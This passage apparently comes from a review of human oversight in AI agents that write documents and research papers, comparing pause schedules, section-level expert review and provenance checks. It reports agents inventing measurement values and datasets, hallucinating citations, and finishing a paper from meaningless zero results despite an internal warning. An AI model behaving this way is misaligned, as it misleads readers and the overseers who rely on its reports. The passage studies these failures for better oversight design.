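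The sample may also be smaller than it looks. ViviDoc's benchmark has 101 topics, but Tang and colleagues don't say how many they used for this comparison. They probably used nine, because all six averages for content richness are multiples of one ninth (4.44 is 40/9 and 4.11 is 37/9), which would be unlikely with whole-number scores on 101 topics.

Planning reduced output per second by 6% on Gemini, 19% on Mistral and 50% on Qwen. At those rates, a page of 50,000 characters would take 99 seconds instead of 93 on Gemini, and 281 seconds instead of 141 on Qwen. Pages with more content take longer still, because the measure is characters per second, not the time to finish a page. A few extra minutes matter little to a teacher who would otherwise need days to build the page, though they make repeated revisions more tedious.

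### A working slider can give a wrong answer

None of these scores measures factual accuracy. The content judge rates breadth and depth, so a page that explains many ideas at length can score well even if some of its explanations are wrong. The program that tests the controls checks only whether the page changes. If moving the slider to 2 changes the circumference label to 40, the slider counts as working even though the number is wrong.

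Chen and colleagues found that a model's output can respond to a user's actions and still be wrong. They gave 30 models detailed plans, and for the best models, scripted actions such as clicks and slider movements succeeded about 90% of the time. But no model passed more than 41% of the functional tests, a rate reached by Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers also inspected 90 outputs by hand and found errors of logic or science, the most common kind, in 53% of them. The pass rates are approximate because some of the test scripts were faulty, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

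*I-WebGenBench* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on building interactive applications from specifications based on scientific papers, and they still had trouble. GPT-5.4's code built successfully at least 97% of the time in every field, but its interaction rate was 48% to 66%. This measure, like ViviDoc's, depends on whether the page's underlying structure changes after an action. It can miss a figure that redraws as an image without changing that structure, so the true rates may be higher, but the results still show that a detailed specification doesn't guarantee a working page.

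ViviDoc's process also doesn't include citing sources. The Planner and Executor rely on what the model learned in training, and participants in the user study asked for a way to retrieve specialized or recent material. Almost half of the benchmark's topics are in mathematics or algorithms, where, unlike in a briefing on last quarter's buses, the model's training is likely to be reliable and a program can often test the result.

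The experiments therefore provide very little evidence about verifiability. The DocSpec makes a page easier to check in one respect, because a reader can compare the figure with a short list of formulas instead of reading the code. But Tang and colleagues did not test whether readers find more errors that way. The experiments better support the longer paper's narrower claim that naive outputs are "difficult to control".

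### What the users reported

The longer paper's user study did include human control. Twelve people with backgrounds in visualization, educational technology or computer science each made two pages on topics of their choice, using the DocSpec, the style options and the chat. They then rated nine statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Easy to learn and use | 5.00 |
| DocSpec gives meaningful control | 4.50 |
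| Style options give meaningful control | 4.17 |
| Chat refines the output effectively | 4.67 |
| Overall document is satisfying | 4.58 |
| Would use again | 4.75 |

One participant valued being able to control the structure and interactions "without writing any code". Others said they couldn't predict what the style options would do without a preview, so they could choose a style but not control the result.

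The ratings have no baseline because the participants never used a naive agent for the same job. They might have rated one highly too, especially if it had a chat. The chat scored slightly higher than the DocSpec, but the average difference of 0.17 is only two points in total across 12 people. Ordinary agents already have chat, so if it accounts for most of the feeling of control, the specification matters less than the paper suggests.

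A stronger study would measure control directly by giving each participant a list of changes to make, such as "start the slider at 3" or "remove the section on history", and counting how many appeared correctly in the finished page. Half the participants would edit a DocSpec and half would send instructions to a naive agent.

### Gains from planning and gains from people

Nobody edited the plans in the quality comparisons, so those comparisons measure the benefit of having a plan. Other content generators show the same benefit without any human input. In *DataMagic* (2026), which makes videos from data, removing the planning agent lowered the average score from 3.89 to 3.44. In *SlideGen* (2025), which makes slides, removing the agent that writes the outline reduced quality the most. *SlideLab* (2026), another slide generator, found that planning helped even when the same model both planned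 and wrote.

This result supports ViviDoc's pipeline but complicates the argument for human control. If a plan that nobody reads improves the output this much, a developer can add one to a fully automatic agent without involving the user. The agent's pages would score just as well, even though it would still be naive.

The argument for showing the plan to a person depends on benefits that general quality scores don't measure, such as how well a page suits a particular lesson. A teacher with ten minutes of class time might delete half the units. The page would suit the lesson better, but an expert rating it blind might give it a lower score because it was less rich. Only the teacher, or a rater who knew what the teacher wanted, could score the improvement. Restoring human editing would therefore not have fixed these comparisons unless the researchers had also changed what they measured.

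Few researchers have tried to separate the two effects. *Auto-Slides* (2025) let learners edit slides interactively but had no group without that feature. Khan and Asif (2025), in *Generative AI Agents for Controllable and Protected Content Creation*, propose the right comparison, running a content generator with and without its human-in-the-loop step, but they have no results. Participants in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) treated direct editing of a plan as the option that gave them the most control but took the most work.

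### A course generator with and without people

The most informative comparison comes from *Instructional Agents* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system that writes university courses. LLM agents with roles such as teacher, instructional designer and teaching assistant define learning objectives, write a syllabus, and then produce slides, scripts and assessments. Yao and colleagues ran the system on five courses with different amounts of human input.

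In autonomous mode, an instructor supplies only the topic. In catalog mode, the instructor first provides a document about the students, the course structure, teaching preferences and the university's rules. Feedback mode lets a person comment on completed work and have the agents redo it. Co-pilot mode uses the same document as catalog mode and also pauses after every subtask so the instructor can approve the result or ask for changes.

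For each course, five experienced instructors rated the materials by how much revision they needed. A score of 3 means moderate revisions and 4 means minor ones. The table shows average scores across the five courses and includes a baseline in which one agent did all the work.

| Setup | Average score | Instructor's time |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 2.33 | Not reported |
| Autonomous | 3.01 | None |
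| Catalog | 3.52 | 10–15 minutes |
| Feedback | 3.45 | 20–30 minutes |
| Co-pilot | 3.74 | 30–45 minutes |

The autonomous group scored 0.68 points higher than the single agent without any human help. Co-pilot mode added another 0.73 points, so people contributed about as much as the division of labor did. ViviDoc's studies could not have shown how much people contributed, because they never compared an edited page with an unedited one.

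The catalog alone accounts for 0.51 of those 0.73 points. Once the instructor had written down the requirements, pausing for feedback at every stage added only 0.22 and took roughly 20 to 30 more minutes. This supports the argument from underspecification, since much of what the autonomous system lacked was information an instructor could supply in a quarter of an hour. It also suggests that a good brief can replace many of the later pauses for feedback, at least for work as conventional as an introductory machine learning course.

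The comparison still doesn't fully isolate the human's contribution. Co-pilot mode processed 2.42 million tokens per course and autonomous mode 1.46 million, so some of the improvement may come from extra attempts. Ruling this out would require a version in which the agents revised their work just as often without a person. The main model, GPT-4o-mini, is also very old, and a stronger one might correctly predict more of the catalog's contents.

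Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their system mostly handles feedback by regenerating the material and doesn't allow precise edits, so this isn't quite a test of an editable specification either. An instructor who objects to week six of the syllabus has to describe the problem and request a new version, which may also change the other weeks.

Their results also cast some doubt on LLM judges like the one in the ViviDoc study. Automated reviewers gave nearly all the course materials scores close to 3, while human reviewers used much more of the scale. The automated reviewers were older models with different instructions, so the finding may not apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Still, it is a reason to want human ratings for the version of ViviDoc without a DocSpec.

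POSED, a lecture generator described in *Faculty Governance by Design* (Ma and Wang, 2026), is closer to ViviDoc in design. It stops for an instructor to edit the learning objectives, then the outline, and then the list of sources before it drafts any slides. The instructor can also replace the outline file. For a lecture on AI hardware, the instructor added a learning objective that the system had not proposed, which an approve-or-reject button wouldn't allow.

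Ma and Wang report that preparing a lecture took about 2 hours of the instructor's time instead of an estimated 10 to 20. Their evaluation covers two lectures by one instructor, and the second author rated the results. They compared POSED with ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM but did not test POSED without the instructor, so its better lecture notes could be due to the staged process, the approved sources or the instructor's edits.

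## Experiments on when a human should intervene

Pausing after every subtask added little to Yao and colleagues' course generator once the instructor had written a good brief. If a few of those pauses produced most of the gain, a designer could keep only those. Finding out which pauses matter requires an experiment that varies the timing of human intervention and keeps the system constant.

### Seven schedules for one research agent

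*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of when a human should intervene. Its system turns a research idea into a finished machine-learning paper in 23 stages. In stages 1 to 8, the system defines the topic, searches and screens the literature, and proposes hypotheses. In stages 9 to 15, it designs, codes and runs experiments, analyzes the results, and decides whether to go on, refine the experiment or change direction. In stages 16 to 23, it drafts, reviews and revises the paper and checks its citations.

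The seven modes differ in where guidance enters the run.

| Mode | Stages that receive guidance |
|---|---|
| Full-Auto | None |
| Gate-Only | Literature screening (5), experiment design (9), final quality check (20) |
| CoPilot | Literature screening (5), hypotheses (8), experiment design (9), result analysis (14), paper draft (17), final quality check (20), plus pauses triggered by uncertainty |
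| Thorough | Eight phase boundaries |
| Step-by-Step | All 23, mostly as simple approvals |
| Pre-Experiment | 5, 8 and 9 |
| Post-Experiment | 14, 17 and 20 |

Liu and colleagues call the uncertainty rule SmartPause. In simplified form, the run stops at stage *s* if

*u*ₛ > θₛ

where *u*ₛ is the system's estimated uncertainty and θₛ is a threshold that depends on the user's history. If the user often overrides the system at a stage, it pauses there more readily. If the user nearly always approves, it carries on without asking. According to AutoResearchClaw's *Human-in-the-Loop Co-Pilot Guide*, the decision also takes into account a quality score for the stage's output and how important the stage is.

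At each pause, a user can approve the output, reject it and send the run back to an earlier stage, edit the file directly, discuss it with the agent, or add guidance for later stages. The guide estimates that each run takes 30 to 60 minutes of human time, compared with two to four hours of work by the system. The co-pilot mode described in the guide pauses at more stages than the six in the experiment, so users get a somewhat different schedule from the one tested.

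### Results on ten topics

Liu and colleagues ran each mode on the same ten topics, which included ways of tuning models and handling unbalanced data. Finished papers received a quality score from 1 to 10, and a score of at least 5 counted as acceptance. Some runs never produced a valid paper. The published acceptance rates leave those runs out, but the fifth column counts them as failures, because a user who asks for ten papers and gets eight would do the same.

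| Mode | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, share of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 | 0 |
| Gate-Only | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 | 3 |
| CoPilot | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 |
| Thorough | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 | 8 |
| Step-by-Step | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 | 23 |
| Pre-Experiment | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 | 3 |
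| Post-Experiment | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 | 3 |

CoPilot is still the best mode after this correction, but its acceptance rate falls from 87.5% to 70%, and it leads Gate-Only by only two topics. Its lead in quality also shrinks if every missing paper gets the lowest possible score of 1. CoPilot then averages 6.0, Step-by-Step 5.2 and Gate-Only 5.0. The papers CoPilot finished scored 2.16 points higher than Step-by-Step's on matched topics, but it finished fewer papers.

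More interventions did not reliably produce better papers. Thorough had three papers accepted with eight interventions, while Gate-Only had five accepted with three interventions. Where the system paused may explain this. Its stages are grouped into eight phases, which end at stages 2, 6, 8, 11, 13, 15, 19 and 23. If Thorough paused at those points, it shared only stage 8 with CoPilot. A reviewer at the end of stage 11 sees the experiment design only after the system has written code for it.

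Step-by-Step's result is harder to explain. Each mode received the same guidance at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step got everything CoPilot got at its six fixed stages, plus approvals at the other 17. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra approvals added noise without information, but they don't show how an approval without guidance would make a paper worse. Chance or CoPilot's extra uncertainty pauses could also explain the difference.

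### Early advice and late advice

Pre-Experiment and Post-Experiment split CoPilot's six stages in half, and each half addresses a different way for a paper to fail.

Early guidance makes the experiment feasible. On one topic, the system planned an experiment with 240 combinations of conditions, too many for its computing budget. The guidance cut the plan to 60 combinations and specified suitable statistical tests. Once the experiments have run, the system can use that advice only by starting again. Late guidance keeps the paper's claims within what the results support, which a person can check only after the results exist.

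The clearest example is topic T10, a comparison of cross-validation strategies on small datasets. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data. It holds back part of the data, trains the model on the rest, tests it on the held-back part, and repeats this with different parts. Strategies differ in how much they hold back. Leave-one-out holds back one item at a time, so a dataset of 100 items needs 100 rounds of training. A strategy's estimation bias is the gap between its estimate and the model's real performance.

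In Full-Auto mode, the system compared eight strategies and found that every one had a bias of exactly zero, with zero variance. Eight different strategies would hardly ever agree exactly, so the experiment had almost certainly failed to measure what it was supposed to. An internal check flagged the identical results, but the run continued and produced a complete paper, which scored 4. The system's safeguard against invented numbers accepted the zeros because the experiment had actually produced them.

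In CoPilot mode, the system received guidance to check that the strategies gave different results, make sure leave-one-out fitted the time limit, and avoid claims the logs didn't support. The system compared nine procedures, found differences between them, and presented the findings as exploratory in a paper that scored 8.

The instruction to look for differences had to come before the experiment. A reviewer who saw only the draft could have required a note that the zeros were meaningless, but the paper still wouldn't have answered the research question. The warning about unsupported claims was useful later, because a draft can recommend one strategy for all small datasets even after a good experiment. A bus briefing could also contain meaningless zeros. If the agent's code compared the timetable with itself, every route would show an excess waiting time of zero, and each zero would trace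 back to a real calculation.

This may be why the two halves did so little separately. Suppose a paper needs both a workable experiment and honest claims, and an unattended run has a 45% chance of each. If the two are independent, 20% of papers succeed (0.45 × 0.45). If good advice raises one of the chances to 85%, 38% succeed, and if it raises both, 72% do. The 45% and 85% were chosen to bring these results close to the observed counts of two, three, three and seven out of ten.

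T10 is weaker evidence that a person was necessary. The system had already detected the problem, so a rule that stopped the run at that warning would have prevented the useless paper. A person or another agent would still have had to design a better experiment. The two runs also differed before the experiment began. The agents debating the hypotheses in the CoPilot run raised concerns about leave-one-out and about whether the design could detect differences, but those in the Full-Auto run did not.

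### What the comparison leaves open

Liu and colleagues scripted all the interventions for each topic, and they don't report whether they had already seen how unattended runs failed on those topics. Their guidance for T10 was to do exactly the check that the Full-Auto run needed, and a live user might not have thought of it.

The script also ties the content of the advice to its timing. Advice about experiment design appeared at stage 9 and advice about claims at stage 17, so the modes differed in what advice the system received as well as when it received it. Thorough may have done badly because it paused at the wrong moments, or because the script contained little advice for those moments.

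A difference of two topics can easily arise by chance. Post-Experiment received no guidance before stage 14, so until then its runs should have gone like Full-Auto's, yet it ended with six valid papers instead of eight. Across all modes, 11 of the 13 invalid runs stopped at stage 17 because the system had no usable measurements to write about. The causes included missing software packages and datasets that wouldn't load, and advice about research design has little effect on these.

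Suppose that, of the ten topics, the seven accepted under CoPilot include both of those accepted under Full-Auto. The modes then differ on five topics, all in CoPilot's favor. If the mode made no difference, a split this lopsided in either direction would occur 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, of the time. Between CoPilot and Gate-Only, the split most favorable to CoPilot is two to zero, and one that lopsided in either direction would occur by chance half the time. The results are therefore fairly good evidence that CoPilot's guidance helps, but almost no evidence that six pauses work better than three.

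Running the system several times might replace some of the human guidance. In a separate test of the system's components, keeping the best of three unattended runs per topic raised average quality from 4.03 to 5.62. This was higher than every mode except CoPilot, but only three papers passed.

Scripted guidance also had a smaller effect in Liu and colleagues' larger test, which covered 25 topics and scored only the experiments and their analysis, from 0 to 1. Guidance raised the score from 0.596 (Full-Auto) to 0.648 (CoPilot). The older system, The AI Scientist v2, scored 0.419, so most of the improvement over it came without human input. Guidance helped most with analyzing results, where the score rose from 0.442 to 0.523.

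The guidance may have affected the scores as well as the paper. In the T10 case, the scores of 4 and 8 came from the pipeline's own quality check at stage 20, where CoPilot also receives guidance. If the other scores came from the same check, they could have the same problem.

Even the number of interventions is uncertain. The results table lists six for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, which match the number of stages, but the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot therefore needed about a quarter as many interventions as Step-by-Step according to the table, but about two-thirds as many according to the text. The text also describes Gate-Only as the only mode with ten valid papers, although Step-by-Step had ten too. *MatHarness* (2026), a system for materials research, keeps a more informative record. It sorts interventions by purpose, such as correcting a simulation, ruling out a method or stopping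 the run, and stores them with the research so that people can trace later conclusions to human decisions.

### Letting the run trigger a pause

A fixed schedule interrupts the user even when everything is going well. SmartPause is meant to avoid this, but Liu and colleagues tested it only as part of CoPilot, so its separate contribution is unknown.

The rule has two likely weaknesses. It depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty, and models often proceed confidently when they shouldn't, as Su and Cardie found with ambiguous questions. It also learns from approvals, so a tired user who clicks "approve" without reading teaches the system to stop requesting approval. The record doesn't distinguish this user from a careful one who found nothing wrong.

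Counting failures is a simpler trigger. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent playing a crafting game asks an expert for help after a set number of failed attempts. On the harder of two tasks, making a stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one failure to three cut the expert's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. But on tasks with many steps, waiting too long made the agent more likely to get into a situation it couldn't escape alone. The best limit therefore depends on how easily the agent can undo its mistakes.

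This trigger works better in a game, where the agent either has a pickaxe or doesn't, than in a report, where an omission produces no signal to count.

People can also watch for patterns without making the agent wait. *MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents at Meta that propose and test changes to the models that rank search suggestions. Engineers change the agents' instructions between rounds without stopping them. After an early version failed eight times in a row at tuning one part of the training process, the engineers told it to try changing the model's architecture instead.

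That streak is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks. The early version's acceptance rate on one of its two ranking systems was 15.6%, and at that rate eight consecutive failures would occur by chance about 26% of the time (0.844⁸). The engineers may well have been right to intervene, since they could see what the agent was trying, but a rule that paused the agent after eight failures in a row would interrupt many normal runs. The acceptance rate rose to 29.6% in a later version, but Li and colleagues don't credit the interventions alone, because they had also changed the objective and the search method.

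### Interrupting at any moment

Some designs leave the timing entirely to the user. In *ResearStudio*, Yang and Weng (2025) built a research agent that shows its plan, files and commands as it works. The user can pause it, edit the plan or correct a script, and run commands before letting it resume. A pause blocks all further calls to the models, so the agent cannot act on the old plan while the user edits it.

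Yang and Weng tested the agent without human involvement on GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning questions with short, exact answers. They report a score of 70.91% in the text but 69.70% in the results table, where it ties with another agent. Either score shows that a system with these controls can perform well when nobody uses them, but the experiment didn't measure how much control they give a user. Yang and Weng acknowledge that they have not yet quantified the benefit of human involvement.

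They also warn that constant monitoring is demanding and that users need expertise to notice subtle errors. A typical task takes about 25 steps over 20 minutes, or one step every 48 seconds. Users who read every step have little time for other work, but if they look away they may miss the moment when a pause would have helped.

An interruption is useful only if the agent handles it well. Suppose that halfway through a run, the official with the bus briefing writes, "Use excess waiting time instead." An agent that starts again wastes the data it has already collected. One that adds the message to its notes may calculate the new measure but leave a sentence about the old percentage in the text.

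*Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a model trained on examples of such messages, including corrections, new files, changes of method, and questions about progress. The system keeps a task board and records which results depend on which sources and earlier steps. When a user changes the method, the agent should discard only the work that depended on the old one. In the bus example, it would keep the location data and the section on fares, but replace the percentage and every sentence based on it. If the user only asks how the work is going, the agent should answer briefly and continue. If the user changes the goal, the agent starts a new task and reuses whatever is still valid.

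The software delivers a message before the model's next step, even if the main agent is waiting for other agents to finish. But it cannot return files to an earlier state, so a user who regrets an instruction can't simply undo its effects.

Apodex's developers say that how agents respond to intervention is worth measuring, but they report no score for it. Their benchmarks cover areas such as finance, science, coding and search, and a separate review grades the agents' logs on 24 points, including evidence and self-correction. The finance score rose from 48.7 to 54.3 when several agents worked together, but it doesn't measure cooperation with a person. The training is a plausible way to address a real problem, but the developers have not published a test of whether it works.

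*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) shows that such a test is feasible. It adapts 165 web tasks so that a simulated user adds, revises or withdraws a requirement while the agent is working. A program can then check whether the final state is right. For a written report, the check would also have to confirm that the agent had removed every claim based on the old instruction.

### Reviewing one section at a time

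Experts can review a report section by section without watching the agents live or having them pause at every stage. *TSASSISTANT* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the drug company Roche that drafts target safety assessments, which predict what harm a drug might do by acting on a particular biological target, such as a protein. Separate agents write the sections on genetics, clinical evidence and other topics, and other agents combine the findings. An expert can edit a section, add sources, or ask the responsible agent to revise it.

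The evaluation measured whether a request for a revision did more good than harm. Experts wrote 12 requests, such as adding the safety record of similar drugs, and the researchers tested each on a separate copy of a report. A domain expert then labeled every changed sentence as beneficial (*B*), neutral (*N*) or harmful (*H*):

net improvement = (*B* − *H*) / (*B* + *N* + *H*)

Of 470 changed sentences, about 341 were beneficial, 104 neutral and 25 harmful, for a net improvement of 67%. "Harmful" included factual errors and the loss of correct information.

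| Type of request | Requests | Changed sentences | Beneficial | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add missing information | 8 | 274 | 79.9% | 2.6% |
| Change priorities | 2 | 113 | 66.4% | 8.0% |
| Make statements consistent | 1 | 63 | 47.6% | 14.3% |
| Correct or add facts | 1 | 20 | 85.0% | 0.0% |

Requests to add information worked best. The only consistency request did the most damage, with nine harmful sentences, perhaps because the agent had to reconcile material from across the report. With just one such request, this result may not apply to consistency edits in general.

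An expert's request at a checkpoint can also introduce errors. The average request changed 39 sentences and made about two of them worse. An expert who asks for one improvement and approves the result without rereading it will therefore often accept a new error. This resembles the damage in DELEGATE-52, except that here an expert wanted the text to change.

Zheng and colleagues argue that reviewing the report section by section lets experts catch a mistake before it spreads into the overall risk assessment. This is plausible, but they did not compare it with a single review at the end. They also say the review starts after the system has drafted the report, when a mistake in the genetics section could already have reached the risk assessment. One person labeled all the sentences, so it is unknown how often a second expert would have disagreed.

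### How many pauses, and where

*IDRBench* provides the only other comparison of timing. Its agent may question a simulated user once while planning, up to three times while researching, and once before writing. Across 100 tasks and seven models, asking questions raised the average score by 6.39 points out of 100. On a subset of 30 tasks, questions helped more during planning than at any other single stage, and asking at all three stages helped most.

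The scores measure how closely each report matches the reference report that the simulated user works from, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. More surprisingly, 19.9% of the reports got worse. Agents can ask about the wrong thing or misuse a good answer.

In *IDRBench*, the best single time for a human to intervene was the planning stage, but in AutoResearchClaw, early and late advice led to the same number of accepted papers. *IDRBench* tests whether a report matches what its user wants, which the agent should ideally learn before it starts searching. AutoResearchClaw's papers also had to make claims that fit their results, which can only be checked once the results exist. Designers should therefore decide which kind of error matters most before choosing when to pause the agent for human input.

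For a bus briefing, both kinds matter. A pause before the agent collects data would let the official choose the measure and the hours covered. A second pause, after the figures are ready but before the text is final, would let the official check whether the figures justify "fairly reliable". This arrangement follows from the reasoning behind the experiments, but none of them tested exactly two pauses.

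Case records suggest that people naturally step in at irregular intervals. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the researchers mostly changed the agent's brief when progress stalled or a new phase began, and left every tactical decision to the agent. Even a light suggestion could have a large effect. The researchers once offered five example directions, and the agent tried versions of all five.

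People sometimes intervene to reduce checking. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) reports on agents that developed algorithms for chip design. In 4 of 16 selected interventions in one project, the researchers cut back reviews and procedures that had displaced the actual work. A technical suggestion they made did not improve the results. Scripted experiments rarely include advice that turns out to be useless, so they probably overstate how much a typical pause helps.

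The evidence supports having some pauses over having none, but it gives no reason to pause at every stage and cannot show whether six pauses are better than three. To distinguish reliably between acceptance rates of 50% and 70%, researchers would need roughly 93 topics per mode instead of ten. Liu and colleagues put the cost of a run at $3 to $15, so running two modes on 93 topics would cost about $560 to $2,800. The main expense would be writing good advice for 93 topics, which would have to be identical in both modes wherever possible so that only its timing changed.

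## Tests of outputs tied to records and sources

Pausing an agent for human review helps only if the reviewer can judge what the agent has produced, and checking a figure or a citation from scratch takes time. Some designs make checking faster by recording where each claim came from, so that a program or a reader can compare the claim with the record.

Suppose the bus briefing contains the sentence "Passengers waited 1.60 minutes longer than the timetable implies", with a link to the operators' location data. A reader could check four properties:

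- The source exists: the link leads to a real dataset.
- The source supports the claim: the data covers this city and period, and the 1.60 describes waiting time, not lateness.
- The computation is reproducible: the same code run on the same data gives 1.60 again.
- The claim answers the question: the figure covers the services the official wanted to know about.

A real source and a reproducible calculation don't guarantee that the figure answers the question.

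### Matching numbers to measurements

Liu and colleagues' AutoResearchClaw records the result of every experimental run in a registry, along with the mean and standard deviation for each condition. Before the agent drafts the paper, a program fills the results tables from the registry. After the draft is finished, another program extracts every number from the text and checks it against the registry's values for the same condition. The paper is rejected if any number in the abstract, experiments or results has no match. In other sections, the program replaces unmatched numbers with a visible placeholder.

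Here is an invented registry for an experiment that compares the accuracy of two methods:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.9% | 81.4% | 81.9% | 81.4% | 0.5 |
| B | 78.8% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 0.8 |

Suppose the abstract reads, "Method A reached 81.4% accuracy and cut training time by 35%." The program finds 81.4 in Method A's row but rejects the paper because it can't find 35. The experiment never measured training time. The program would also reject "Method B reached 81.4%", because that value belongs to Method A. It can even reject a true statement, such as that Method A leads by 1.8 points. That lead follows from the two means, but the registry won't contain it unless the experiment's code calculated it.

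The agent can read the registry but not change it. A read-only program reports the measurements, and the experiments run without internet access, so the agent's code can't download ready-made results. These precautions would not have caught the datasets that Luo and colleagues' AI scientists made up, because an experiment on invented data still produces real measurements.

### Checking citations

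AutoResearchClaw checks each reference's DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) with CrossRef, searches for a similar title in OpenAlex, looks up any identifier from the preprint archive arXiv, and falls back on Semantic Scholar. An LLM then judges whether the reference is relevant and labels it verified, suspicious or hallucinated. The system deletes hallucinated references before it finalizes a draft.

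This process tests whether a work exists and is on topic, but not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Most of the accurate citations in KPMG's withdrawn report pointed to works that didn't support the report's claims. Deleting a bad reference also doesn't provide a replacement. When Liu and colleagues inspected finished papers, they found a few places where the system had removed a citation and left the sentence unchanged. One paper cited only two works.

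*Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) also tries to check whether evidence supports a finding. The system explores a collection of documents and writes reports on what it finds. Before the system writes a report, a second agent receives the main finding without its citations, splits it into small claims, and searches for evidence on each one. The second agent can't see how the first reached the finding. It marks each claim as supported or not, and if the average across claims is low, the finding goes back for revision.

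One run produced the finding that hiring more health and care workers could soften the effects of automation on jobs. The verifier rechecked five facts, including a projected shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, and gave the finding 8 out of 10. It noted that the effect on workers' share of national income was still an inference that nobody had quantified.

After Nomad writes the report, a citation auditor compares each sentence with the stored sources, adds missing citations and removes unsupported ones. The auditor can attach a source that the writing model never used. A reader can use that source to check the sentence, but the link doesn't record where the sentence came from, so it isn't provenance.

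Jia and colleagues also score numbers by fixed rules. A number earns 1 point if it appears in a source cited in the same sentence, and 0.4 if its sentence cites a different source and the number appears only in a source cited elsewhere in the section. It earns 0 if the cited sources are readable but neither they nor the agent's own records contain it. A section whose four numbers earn 1, 1, 0.4 and 0 scores their average, 0.6.

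These rules are easy to apply, but they compare only digits. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a report states that revenue grew 15% and cites a source in which the number of users grew 15%. The numbers match, but the source doesn't support the claim, so a separate test has to judge the meaning.

### Removing the verification

Liu and colleagues tested what each part of AutoResearchClaw contributes by removing parts and running the system on ten topics without human guidance. They ran each version three times per topic, kept the best-scoring paper, and checked it by hand for invented values.

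| Version | Topics with a finished paper | Average quality | Accepted | Invented values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 10 | 5.62 | 3 | None found |
| No debate between agents | 10 | 4.25 | 1 | None found |
| No repair of failed code | 6 | 4.83 | 1 | None found |
| No lessons from earlier runs | 9 | 5.14 | 2 | None found |
| No verification | 10 | 5.48 | 5 | Found |
| No debate or code repair | 4 | 3.47 | 0 | None found |

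Without verification, the number of accepted papers rose from three to five, but three of the five contained values that appeared in no measurement record.

The quality score did not screen out invented results. Luo and colleagues' auditor had similar difficulty when it was given papers without their logs. Keeping the best of three papers may have led to more invented results, because a result that makes a paper look stronger also makes it more likely to be selected. A single run might therefore produce fewer invented values. Ten topics are also too few to estimate a rate.

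In the debate, agents with different roles criticize the hypotheses and results. Removing it lowered quality the most but led to no invented values. A developer who looked only at quality and acceptance would keep the debate and might well drop the verification.

Verification also blocks some papers for reasons unrelated to fabrication, such as a missing software package. Liu and colleagues propose that the system instead produce a draft with the cause of the failure at the top.

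A number can also match its record and still be worthless, like the zeros in the unattended T10 paper. None of the 51 metrics recorded in that run showed a difference between the eight methods it compared. The program checks only that the text matches the record, so it can't detect when the record fails to answer the research question. It would also pass a bus briefing whose figure is correct and fully recorded but covers only weekday mornings.

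### Linking conclusions to calculations

A registry works for individual measurements, but reports also contain conclusions drawn from several of them. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained an agent to build a graph of its evidence as it analyzes data. The graph contains data (files and calculated values) and claims (statements in ordinary language). It grows in three ways:

1. **Compute:** when the agent runs code, the software automatically records which earlier values each new value came from.
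2. **Bind:** the agent attaches a claim to an existing value.
3. **Infer:** the agent derives a new claim from earlier ones and writes down its reasoning.

For the bus briefing, the software would record that the value 1.60 came from the gaps between buses, and that the gaps came from the location file. The agent would bind the value to the claim "Passengers on route 14 waited 1.60 minutes longer than the timetable implies." If another file gave the council's target as 1.25 minutes, the agent could infer that route 14 missed the target.

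Jin and colleagues call a conclusion verifiable only if a reader can trace every claim behind it to raw data. A reader who doubts the conclusion can follow the chain of claims to the weak step without reading the whole log.

In the bind step, the software rejects a claim attached to a value that doesn't exist, but it doesn't check whether the claim is true. It would accept "punctuality rose by 1.60 points" attached to the waiting time. An agent could also type an invented number into its code and bind a claim to it. That number would exist as a value but wouldn't trace back to a file, so an auditor has to follow the links all the way back to detect the problem.

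The training rewards good evidence as well as good answers:

reward = share of steps whose code ran + average inference score + answer score

A separate model scores each inference 1 if the conclusion follows from its premises and −0.5 if it doesn't. If nine of ten steps run, three of four inferences are sound, and the answer scores 0.8, the reward is 0.9 + (3 − 0.5)/4 + 0.8 = 2.325.

The table compares VeriGraph with agents that use ordinary code tools and with versions of VeriGraph that had less training. The grounding rate is the share of claims in an answer that an LLM judge can recover from the evidence the agent exposes.

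| Agent | Overall task score | Grounding rate |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph | 73.68 | 87.61% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.22 | 73.57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.01 | 78.52% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model VeriGraph is built on | 62.35 | 59.52% |
| VeriGraph before reward-based training | 70.42 | 85.29% |
| VeriGraph rewarded only for final answers | 65.35 | 76.46% |
| VeriGraph without practice on complete tasks | 37.78 | 95.01% |

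VeriGraph roughly matched much larger models on the tasks and had better evidence for its claims. The grounding rate probably favors VeriGraph somewhat, because the other agents leave an ordinary log rather than a graph built for tracing claims. Even so, about one in eight of its claims lacked recoverable support.

Rewarding only final answers lowered the grounding rate by almost 9 points compared with the version before reward-based training, and also lowered the task score. The version with the highest grounding rate was the least useful because its claims rarely answered the question. It had been trained on the individual steps but never on a complete task, and its score on questions about tables fell from 74 to 6.

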